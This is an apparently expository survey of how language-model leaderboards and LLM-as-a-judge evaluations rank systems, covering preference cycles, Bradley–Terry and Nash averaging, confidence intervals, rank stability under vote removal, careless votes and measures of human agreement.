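In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each system's answers with those of one fixed baseline. They picked four trios of chat models with larger or smaller gaps in ability. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged every pair in each trio on every instruction, seeing the answers in both orders to offset their bias towards one position.

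| Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the coin-toss rate whichever models it compared. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed its preference in at least one of the three pairs, so its cycles reveal little about the answers. GPT-4-Turbo produced far fewer cycles, most often when all three models were closely matched. Some of these cycles occurred on instructions where its preferences were the same in both orders, so position bias cannot be the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are similar in quality, the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs.

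Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions removed the cycles, so no three of the 20 models beat one another in a circle. Smaller departures from Bradley–Terry remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also a competitor, won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry then predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. These three results satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity and break only the stricter rule that odds multiply along a chain.

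The choice of baseline affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline and ranked all the models by their win rate against it. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists, and on average, two lists gave the same rank to 61% of the models. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the lists would differ only through chance and ties. But these figures count even a swap between two nearly equal models as a change for both, so they don't show how many of the changes were large.

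Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles one document at a time. Four models judged eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of trios were cycles, depending on the judge, but between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one. On fluency, the share of documents reached 67% with one judge. Gupta and Kumar argue that inconsistency is widespread despite the low averages. However, eight systems form 56 trios per document, so even a rate of 0.8% means roughly one cycle for every two documents. More strikingly, Mistral Small 3.1 produced cycles in 30% of trios on one document, more than coin tosses would on average, so its verdicts on that document are useless for ranking the systems.

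The number of cycles a study finds depends heavily on what it compares. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found none among four models, one of which beat all the others. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. It treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. A slow, accurate model and a fast, inaccurate one win on different measures, so cycles form easily. The total is also less surprising because the study searched every set of three measures in each subject and counted the subject if it found even one cycle.

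None of these studies measured how often human votes on Arena form cycles.

### Cycles among agents in a card game

In a game, the rules determine the winner, so an inconsistent judge cannot cause the cycles. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) describes agents trained to play the two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. The five training recipes differed in the teachers the agents first copied and the opponents they then practised against. Ten agents from each recipe met in a round robin, where every agent played every other agent 500 times, for 612,500 games in all.

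Among the top 20 agents, 15% of trios form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Some of these cycles may be due to luck, since the weaker of two closely matched agents can easily win more than half of 500 games. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by a margin whose 95% interval excluded an even split. If the ratings ordered the agents correctly, luck should produce about five such pairs at most.

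The cycles affected which competitor came first. Every pair played equally often, so the Bradley–Terry order matches the order by total games won.

| Agent | Games won | Bradley–Terry rank | Opponents beaten | Rank by opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 58.5% | 1 | 38 of 49 | 8 |
| Y | 57.0% | 2 | 47 of 49 | 1 |

X won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest, while Y won between 49% and 70% against every opponent. X gained its lead by beating weaker agents heavily, so Y would be the safer choice against an unknown agent from the same field. In a second tournament among the top 20, with 2,000 games per pair, X ranked second by Bradley–Terry rating even though it lost to 11 of its 19 opponents.

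Ananda Kumar then had these 20 agents play 200 games each against two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B, which received the same information as text. The agents won between 82.5% and 92.8% of their games. Their ranking against the language models had almost no relation to their ranking against one another. The Spearman correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders, was −0.12 for the ranking by opponents beaten and −0.28 for Bradley–Terry. The agent ranked last by both methods tied for first against the language models.

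With only 20 agents, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. All 20 had qualified by ranking high in the first tournament, and a narrow range of ability tends to weaken any correlation. The result shows that ratings were no help in choosing among the best agents, but they may still help predict how a wider range of agents would do against outside opponents.

Training may explain the pattern. One recipe always drew at least 40% of practice opponents from a fixed set of outsiders, while agents trained with the other recipes mostly ended up playing earlier copies of themselves. Its three agents in the top 20 had the best results against language models but finished 16th, 17th and 20th against the other trained agents. Ananda Kumar ran each recipe with only one random seed, so the link to training is tentative.

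### Round robins and voting rules

The simplest remedy is to replace the single baseline with a round robin. Xu and colleagues did this for their 20 models, fitted Bradley–Terry scores, and compared the result with Arena's human ranking, using versions of both that adjust for the length or style of answers. The round robin raised Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two orders match, from 0.821 to 0.863 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gain was modest, as the number of pairs in the wrong order fell only from 17 to 13 out of 190. Controlling for answer length had a much larger effect, since without it the round robin put 30 pairs in the wrong order.

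In a round robin, each new model has to meet every existing one. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of pairings with a method like binary search, which uses the scores so far to pick the next opponent near the new model's own level. By their formula, adding a model to a leaderboard of 427 would take 9 pairings instead of hundreds. In their tests, this matched the human ranking almost as well as the full round robin. Neither method solves the problem of copies, which arose in the example with two Rocks even though that was a full round robin.

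Voting rules rank systems by who beats whom, without assuming a strength for each. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proposes using them to rank agents, treating each task as a voter. Copeland's rule counts how many opponents a system beats, much like the second ranking in the card game. It ignores margins, so a 52–48 win counts as much as a 70–30 one. Copies can still distort the ranking, since Paper beats both copies of Rock and would again come first. The Schulze rule considers chains of wins from one system to another and rates each chain by its weakest win. In the Rock–Paper–Scissors example, every chain has a strength of 90%, so all the systems tie, with or without the copy.

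The choice of ranking method made little difference on real verdicts. Gupta and Kumar compared win rates, Bradley–Terry, the Schulze rule and two methods that seek the order contradicting the fewest results. For each judging model, the methods' agreement with human coherence scores differed by at most 0.07 in Kendall's tau, equivalent to reversing one pair among the eight systems. Replacing the worst judge with the best changed agreement by the equivalent of nine pairs. When cycles are rare, choosing a better judge helps far more than changing the ranking method.

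A voting rule can protect a ranking against copies of models but not against copies of prompts, because each prompt is a vote and the rule is meant to count every vote. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this protection is not enough for sites like Arena. Whether it is enough depends on what the ranking should measure. If a thousand people really ask for nearly the same thing, a measure of user preference should count all thousand requests, but a measure of general ability perhaps should not.

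### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that adding copies of a system does not change the results. It treats the win matrix as a two-player game in which each player picks a mix of systems in chosen proportions. A player's score is the average log-odds of its mix beating the other player's. The method finds the mix that no other mix can beat on average, or the most even one if there are several. Each system's score is its average log-odds against that mix.

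For Rock, Paper and Scissors, the mix is one third each, and every system scores zero. Adding the copy of Rock splits Rock's third into one sixth for each of the two Rocks, and every score stays at zero.

The method has a serious drawback, which is that a tiny change in results can shift its scores sharply. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, A beats B in 82% of battles, B beats C in 82%, and A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.1% of its battles against A, the three form a cycle and all get the same score. If A wins 50.1% instead, A beats both others, so the mix consists of A alone and only results against A count. B then drops about 260 points on the Elo scale, while C stays almost level with A despite losing heavily to B. A handful of votes could cause that jump but would barely move Bradley–Terry scores.

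Nash averaging can also weight tasks, giving the most weight to those that separate the best systems. Balduzzi and colleagues used it on 20 players, including a human baseline, across 54 Atari games, and found the human tied for first with the best agents. They concluded that the usual average had favoured games that suited the agents. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks and ignore most of the data. Users also lose control over which tasks matter, so a ranking of chat models could depend on prompts that few people type.

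According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Nash averaging is a rediscovered and more general form of maximal lotteries, an older idea from voting theory. Nash averaging's protection against copies holds for two-player games. Earlier extensions to more players did not guarantee this protection, and *Deviation Ratings* proposes a method that does.

### More than one score per model

A rating system can represent cycles if it gives each model more numbers. A list of skills added up with fixed weights is not enough, because the sum is again a single number. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo instead adds a term that depends on the pairing. In its simplest version, each model has a rating θ and two further numbers, x and y:

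log-odds of A beating B = θ_A − θ_B + (x_A y_B − y_A x_B)

If Rock, Scissors and Paper have equal ratings and their x and y values are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1.59, the formula gives the winner of each pairing exactly the right chance, 90%. For the three Go programs, it predicted the correct favourite in every pairing. It gave Zen a 55% chance against the value variant, compared with an actual figure of 60%. Some of that improvement is automatic, since extra numbers always allow a closer fit.

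*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) develops a similar statistical model, which allows more complex patterns in the win matrix than a single score can produce. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* instead fits several Bradley–Terry rankings at once, each with its own share of the verdicts, and allows some verdicts to be random. In tests on artificial data, this method reliably recovered up to four hidden rankings but did worse with five.

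These models predict battles better where there are cycles, but they don't give a single order, and the extra numbers are hard to interpret. Adding copies of a competitor can still distort multidimensional Elo. An evaluator who only wants accurate win rates could drop the curve that converts score differences into win rates and assume only strong stochastic transitivity. Shah and colleagues prove that this needs hardly more data than a single-score model, although the most accurate method they analyse takes too much computation to be practical when there are many competitors.

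### Separate ratings by task

When cycles come from mixing different kinds of requests, it is easier to split the battles by kind. In the example with coders, letter writers and fact seekers, a separate table for each group would have a clear order.

The gap between two models can vary a lot from task to task. *Chatbot Arena* compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% on programming games in Python, 67% on poetry and 53% on film recommendations. Its Elo lead would be about 585 points for the games and 23 for the films. Thirty prompts per topic are too few for precise figures, but chance cannot explain a difference that large. A single overall rating would not show that someone who wants film recommendations could use the weaker model and hardly notice.

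Rating models separately by category leaves fewer votes for each table, so the error margins grow. Someone must also choose the categories, and a category such as "coding" may still mix requests that different models handle best. A user with varied needs still has to decide how much each table matters.

### Why a false model can still be useful

Chiang and colleagues knew that the Bradley–Terry model might be wrong, and they defend using it anyway in *Chatbot Arena*. They define the true scores as those that would best fit the real win rates if every pair of models counted equally. Such scores exist even if no set of scores fits perfectly, just as a straight line can be the best summary of points that lie on a curve. They calculate the error margins with a "sandwich" formula, which uses the actual scatter of the results and stays valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is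 false.

This defence covers the scores but not the predicted win rate for each pair. In the Rock–Paper–Scissors example, the best-fitting scores are equal, and with enough battles their margins of error would be narrow and correct. The predicted win rates would still be off by 40 percentage points.

The appendix to *Chatbot Arena* describes a version of the score that doesn't use the logistic assumption. It scores a model by averaging log-odds along all the chains of pairings that lead to it. The scores match the usual ones if the Bradley–Terry model holds, and they remain clearly defined, with valid margins of error, even if results are not transitive. But the average depends on which models are in the pool, so copies can affect these scores too.

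In a full round robin, the Bradley–Terry order is the order by average win rate against the pool. This order is useful if the pool resembles the alternatives a user would consider. It is also fairly reliable for models far apart in the table, because Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles less often when the models differed more in strength. The average is less reliable for close neighbours, and direct battles between them, if there are enough, are a better guide for choosing between two. Ananda Kumar recommends publishing the rating alongside the number of opponents beaten and the results against outsiders.

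## How certain and how stable the ranks are

It takes many direct battles to show which of two closely ranked models is better. Suppose A beats B in 514 of 1,000 battles without ties, a lead of about 10 points. Another 1,000 battles could easily put B ahead, because they would involve different voters and prompts. Evaluators express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. Here the interval for A's win rate runs from 48.3% to 54.5%, so A could be between 12 points behind B and 31 points ahead.

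### How many votes a small lead needs

If A's win rate is p, the standard error of an estimate from n votes is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The interval excludes an even split when

n > 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

| A's lead in points | A's win rate | Decisive direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 |
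| 50 | 57.1% | 184 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The table also assumes that A wins exactly as often as expected. In practice, A would win less often than that about half the time, and the interval would then include an even split. An evaluator needs about 9,500 votes for an 80% chance of establishing a 10-point lead. If 35% of battles end in a tie and the evaluator drops them, collecting 4,600 decisive votes takes about 7,100 battles.

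Spread evenly over all pairs, the votes on Arena's text leaderboard could establish only leads of about 68 points or more. The Bradley–Terry fit is more precise because it also uses each model's results against other opponents. For a model with n decisive battles against opponents of similar strength whose scores are already well known, the margin of error is roughly

681 / √n points

With 10,000 such battles, the margin is about 7 points either way. This precision comes from indirect evidence, so it depends on the assumption that odds multiply along a chain of models.

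### What more votes cannot fix

A confidence interval covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which votes came in. If a site's visitors like long answers more than a company's customers do, another million votes from those visitors will only measure their taste more precisely. A different pool of annotators might rank the models differently, and the published interval doesn't show by how much.

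*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, 2026) found that rankings based on human votes also vary substantially with the kind of prompt, and that many apparent differences in rank are too small to distinguish statistically. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) therefore separates a confidence interval for a model's performance on known tasks from a prediction interval for its rank on a new task. More data narrows the confidence interval, but the prediction interval may stay as wide as before if the model is good at some tasks and bad at others.

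The usual calculation also treats votes as independent. The 243,329 votes described in *Chatbot Arena* came from 90,051 users, so many people voted more than once. If each person has consistent habits, ten votes from one person carry less information than ten votes from ten people, so the intervals are too narrow.

### Bootstrap and sandwich intervals

Evaluators can estimate sampling error for a whole leaderboard with a formula or by resampling. In the bootstrap, a resampling method, they randomly draw a new set of battles from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, until it is the same size as the original. They fit new scores to this set and repeat the process hundreds of times. The spread of a model's scores across the repetitions gives its interval.

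The "sandwich" formula needs only one fit. It estimates the variances of the scores as

H⁻¹ V H⁻¹

H, the curvature of the log-likelihood, measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values. V adds up the squared slopes from the individual battles, so it reflects how far the real results scattered around the predictions. The sandwich formula is named for the two copies of H⁻¹ that enclose V. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, V is close to H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹, the textbook variance. Otherwise, V and H can differ, and only the sandwich formula remains valid.

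*Chatbot Arena* found in its tests that the two methods gave almost identical intervals, and chose the sandwich method because its intervals were smaller in large samples. It also simulated votes between models with known true scores. The intervals contained the true scores about as often as intended regardless of the number of models, though they widened as models were added. The simulated votes came from a Bradley–Terry model, so the test confirms that the intervals account for sampling error, but not that they remain accurate when voters are biased.

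### From intervals to shared ranks

Arena originally gave each model the rank

1 + (number of models whose interval lies entirely above its own)

Models with overlapping intervals could therefore share a rank. This rule gave only the best rank that a model could plausibly have. On 14 November 2025, Arena began to publish a raw rank and a rank spread instead. The raw rank orders the models by score, with no ties. The rank spread gives a best and a worst rank. The best rank follows the old formula, and the worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above the model's own lower limit. The worst rank is the one the model would have if its true score were at the bottom of its interval and every other model's were at the top.

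Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to about 140,000 public Arena votes, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles each.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1126 | 1120–1133 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 1083 | 1076–1089 | 2 | 2–7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 1070 | 1062–1077 | 7 | 2–8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1064 | 1058–1070 | 8 | 4–8 |
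| GPT-4.1 | 1030 | 1023–1037 | 12 | 10–19 |
| o4-mini | 1026 | 1018–1033 | 17 | 10–20 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first. GPT-4.1 is five places above o4-mini by raw rank, but only about 5 points separate them, and either could be the better model. Ranks are least certain where many models have similar scores, as in the middle of this table.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. o3 (2–7) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (4–8) are tied by this definition, but o3's score interval lies entirely above Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so the votes are enough to distinguish them. Their rank spreads overlap only because each model is also hard to tell apart from some of the models between them. Score intervals are therefore better for comparing two particular models.

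Two models can differ in strength even when their score intervals overlap. The intervals for o3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick overlap by about a point, but their scores differ by 13 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points. Someone who had planned in advance to compare just these two models could therefore conclude that o3 is better.

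A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once, though, and each one adds to the chance that luck will look like a real difference. Neuhof and Benjamini corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. Their rank ranges matched Arena's for 23 of the 45 models and were wider for 21, usually by only a few places, which suggests that Arena's ranges are slightly too narrow.

The correction gives each model's range a 95% chance of being right, so some ranges in a long table are still likely to be wrong. To have 95% confidence in the whole table, an evaluator needs intervals for the pairwise differences that are all correct at the same time with 95% confidence. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) constructs such intervals for votes collected while the choice of pairs changes. The evaluator can then find a model's best possible rank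 by counting the models that are better according to these intervals, and its worst by counting those that are worse.

Ranges made by resampling the ranks themselves can miss the true ranks far too often when models are equally good. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, these bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time without exact ties, but only 66% of the time with them. Their own method stayed at 98% with ties.

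### Choosing which pairs to compare

A site that chooses which models to compare can collect votes where they reduce uncertainty fastest. The rule in *Chatbot Arena* picks each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval for that pair's win rate. If one evenly matched pair has 100 votes and another has 1,000, one more vote shrinks the first pair's interval about 32 times as much, so the rule picks that pair about 32 times as often. The rule also favours close contests, because votes vary more when a pair splits 50–50 than when it splits 90–10.

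In simulation, the rule cut the votes needed to estimate the win matrix by about a third, but it cut those needed for the Bradley–Terry scores only from 17,200 to 16,400. A model's score already draws on all its battles, so it matters less which opponent the next vote involves.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tried to narrow the interval of one chosen model by calculating which new battle would narrow it most. Twelve added battles narrowed the interval by between 0.17% and 0.72% on average, depending on the dataset, because any twelve battles can have little effect when thousands of votes are already recorded. The method did slightly better overall than a rule like Arena's and much better than random pairing, which had almost no effect.

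### Removing the most influential votes

Another way to test a ranking's stability is to find how few votes need to be deleted to change it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast method for doing this. Trying every possible deletion is infeasible, since there are more than 10^194 ways to pick 57 votes out of 57,000.

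Their method starts with a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes. It then takes the leader and its closest rival and estimates how much the gap between their scores would change if each vote were missing. Removing one vote changes the scores by approximately

−H⁻¹ x (S − E)

Here H is the same curvature as in the sandwich formula, x records which two models met, and S and E are the actual and expected results, as in the Elo formula. Upsets therefore affect the scores most. If a favourite had a 90% chance of winning, removing its loss moves the scores nine times as much as removing one of its wins against the same opponent.

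The method removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a set limit, and refits the scores from scratch. If the order hasn't changed, it moves on to the next-closest rival. The same procedure can test whether any model drops out of the top five or top ten. Huang and colleagues count a change only if the exact refit confirms it, so every change they report is real. The search can still miss some changes, because several votes may change the order together even if none has much effect alone. The method took under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

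They applied it to historical data from Arena and its specialised sites, to two sports, and to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions written to separate strong models from weak ones. The table shows how many results they removed to change the leader.

| Dataset | Judge | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | rules of the game | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
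| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | rules of the game | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. In both votes, a GPT-4 preview had lost to a much weaker model, though GPT-5.1 rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in MIT News' *Study* (2026) that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or been unsure.

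MT-Bench's ranking was more stable, with GPT-4 losing first place to Claude-v1 only after 92 judgments were removed. Huang and colleagues think its carefully designed questions and expert annotators, most of them graduate students, may be the reason. But MT-Bench compared only six models, which leaves fewer close rivals, so the result doesn't show how much the questions or the annotators helped.

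Sports rankings can be fragile too, even though rules rather than human opinion decide who wins. In basketball, 17 games out of more than 100,000 were enough to change the top team. In tennis, six matches were enough, although they were a much larger share of a small dataset. A small percentage can make a ranking look fragile just because the dataset contains many battles between competitors far from the top.

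Rankings based on human votes and on a language model's verdicts were about equally fragile, so replacing people with a model does not reliably make a ranking more stable. On Chatbot Arena, removing three human votes or nine model verdicts was enough to change the top five, while changing the top three required removing 29 human votes or 24 model verdicts. On MT-Bench, the rankings based on model verdicts were more fragile at every cutoff tested.

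### Why two votes can be enough

The two-vote result is alarming only if the leader was supposed to be clearly ahead. Suppose A has won 2,319 of 4,637 direct battles with B and lost the other 2,318. Removing two of A's wins puts B ahead, but A's lead was less than a tenth of a rating point, which was too small to rely on. Arena's original rule would have ranked the two GPT-4 previews joint first, because scores that close always have overlapping intervals.

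Deleting votes can also reverse a lead that is statistically sound. At the threshold in the first table, a model with a 10-point lead has won about 2,385 of 4,636 battles. Removing 135 of its wins, or 2.9% of the votes, would put it behind. Chance would almost never produce such a one-sided removal. Huang and colleagues search for the most damaging deletion possible, while a confidence interval describes the variation expected from random sampling.

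They also deleted 1% of the results at random, 100 times for each dataset. The leader changed in 23 of the 100 trials on the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, and never on any other dataset. Removing 575 random votes from Chatbot Arena thus usually affected the top rank less than removing the two most influential votes.

The top rank is fragile largely because the lead is small. When Huang and colleagues took the second-placed GPT-4 preview out of the Chatbot Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes to change which model ranked first. When they took out the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. That is still only 0.1% of the votes in the dataset, but most votes in the dataset were about other models.

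The overall order is much more stable than the top place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed 30 of the same 57,477 votes, chosen to disturb the complete ranking of 64 models as much as possible. Kendall's tau between the old and new orders was still about 0.994, which means only about six of the 2,016 pairs of models changed places. Reversing 30 votes instead of removing them changed the order of about 15 pairs. Removing a model and all its battles can reorder much more of the table.

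They also tested how many changes it takes to move one model's interval entirely above another's. Between ranks 22 and 23, removing two votes was enough to swap the scores, but separating the intervals in the new order took 19. Across their datasets, separating the intervals took 13 times as many changes on average as swapping the scores. Readers who check the intervals can therefore avoid being misled by the most trivial reversals, though 19 votes is still a small number.

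Huang and colleagues give a good reason to test whether deleting a few votes changes the leader, even though nobody deletes votes this way in practice. Confidence intervals assume that votes are independent draws from the population of interest, but Arena's visitors are not a random sample of any population. If a few unusual votes decide the top place, a slightly different crowd could easily have chosen another leader. The test detects this dependence without assuming random sampling, but it doesn't measure how likely a different crowd would be to change the result.

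A near-tie at the top mostly helps someone choosing a model, because either model would do about equally well on the site's mix of prompts and the user can decide on price, speed or results on their own tasks. The fragility of the ranking matters more when a company advertises first place or an investor treats it as proof of a technical lead. Huang and colleagues suggest that sites ask voters how confident they are and filter out prompts that don't distinguish between models, which could make real differences easier to see.

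### Careless and planted votes

Some visitors may vote almost at random, because the site gives them free access to models whether or not they vote carefully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated this in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, using the same Chatbot Arena dataset. They treated the original ranking as correct, gave random labels to 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes, and tracked three models.

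| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

When 10% of the labels were random, one of the three models fell five places, another rose five and the third kept its rank. Random votes pull scores together, but at 10% they shrink a 100-point lead only to about 90. The rank changes come from the added noise, which can move a model several places where scores are close. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, which made their ranks easier to disturb. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless, so the experiment shows only what could happen if 10% were.

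Careless votes are hard to find because honest voters also disagree, especially about subjective questions. *Chatbot Arena* tests for them by comparing each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flagging users whose pattern is very unlikely. The team tried this on 25 users who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times and 25 who seemed normal. A strict setting flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 abnormal users. A looser setting caught 21 of the 25 abnormal users but also flagged eight normal ones.

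People can also plant votes to promote a model. Platforms try to prevent this with bot checks, voting limits and screening for unusual behaviour.

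## What it means to agree with human preferences

"Tracking human preferences" can mean three different things, so a leaderboard with honest voters and narrow error margins can still fail to do it.

Vote-level agreement is the share of individual battles on which two judges pick the same winner. It matters to a developer who uses verdicts one at a time, for instance as training data. Ranking-level agreement is how closely two sets of judges match in how they rank the systems, which evaluators often measure with Kendall's tau. It is enough for someone who only wants to know which model is better overall. Population-level agreement means that the judges have the same preferences as the wider group who will use the systems. A company that picks a customer-service model from a public leaderboard relies on it and usually doesn't check it.

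### Counting matching verdicts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. In the study, 58 people compared models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. On the opening questions, two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time when a tie counted as a verdict, and 81% of the time when ties were excluded.

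The first figure rests on 721 comparisons and the second on 479, which is enough to work out roughly how the verdicts were distributed.

| Verdicts of two people | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 388 | 54% |
| Both a tie | 66 | 9% |
| One winner, one tie | 176 | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 91 | 13% |

Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether there was a winner. Some evaluators count it as agreement when one judge picks a winner and the other calls a tie, since the two verdicts do not contradict each other. That rule would give 87% here. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) compares the verdicts of two judging models, and the same rule raised one of its agreement rates from 30.5% to 86.5%. An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how ties were counted.

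Two judges who choose at random also agree sometimes, half the time with two equally common verdicts and a third of the time with three. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With those chance rates, the 63% on MT-Bench becomes a kappa of 0.45 and the 81% becomes 0.62.

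Chance agreement is much higher when one verdict is far more common than the others. In one quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators gave the same label to 97.75% of the items. Nearly all the labels were the same, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was −0.01. Their agreement on the common label does not show whether they could agree on the exceptions. The same problem arises on a leaderboard when one model wins almost every battle.

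### Agreement between people as the benchmark

No judge can match everyone when people disagree, so evaluators usually compare how often a judge agrees with people to how often people agree with one another. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another if it consistently picks the majority's choice. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two random people then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 90% of the time. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people was 85%, compared with 81% between people.

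How much people agree with each other also depends heavily on the question. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science undergraduates unlimited time to evaluate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, and let them ask for clarification. The students assessed five qualities, including reasoning and writing style, for four pairs of models. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, never exceeded 0.27 and was below zero in 5 of the 20 cases.

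Arena's own votes cannot show how often its users agree, because each prompt receives only one vote (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*). Measuring agreement on individual votes requires other people to judge the same battles.

### When errors change the order

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 70 of 100 battles. A careless judge reverses 30% of verdicts at random, so A keeps 49 of its 70 wins and gains 9 of B's 30, for a total of 58. A biased judge reverses 30% of A's wins but none of B's, so A ends up with 49.

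| Judge | Agreement with people | A's recorded wins | Recorded leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 70 | A |
| 30% of all verdicts reversed at random | 70% | 58 | A |
| 30% of A's wins given to B | 79% | 49 | B |

The biased judge agrees with people more often than the careless one but gets the order wrong. A judge can therefore have high vote-level agreement and still produce an incorrect ranking, or have low agreement and produce a correct one.

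If a judge reverses a share e of verdicts at random, a true win rate p appears as

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

The better model stays ahead as long as the error rate e is below one half. If every pair of models meets equally often and e is the same for all, the whole ranking keeps its order, given enough votes. But errors shrink the gaps between ratings. In the example, they reduce A's lead from 147 Elo points to 56 and raise the number of votes needed to rule out an even split from about 20 to about 146.

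A ranking can also reflect its voters' preferences accurately without matching those of another group. Suppose programmers prefer A to B in 60% of battles and everyone else prefers A in 30%. On a site where 80% of voters are programmers, A wins 54% of battles. Among a company's customers, 20% of whom are programmers, A would win only 36%. The site therefore ranks A above B, which is the wrong order for the company even though no voter made a mistake.

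### Arena's check against experts

In early 2024, *Chatbot Arena* reported the site's best-known test of its voters. Graduate students, serving as experts, rejudged 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

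The team concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a correct answer, and most of the crowd's additional disagreement to mistakes such as overlooking factual errors.

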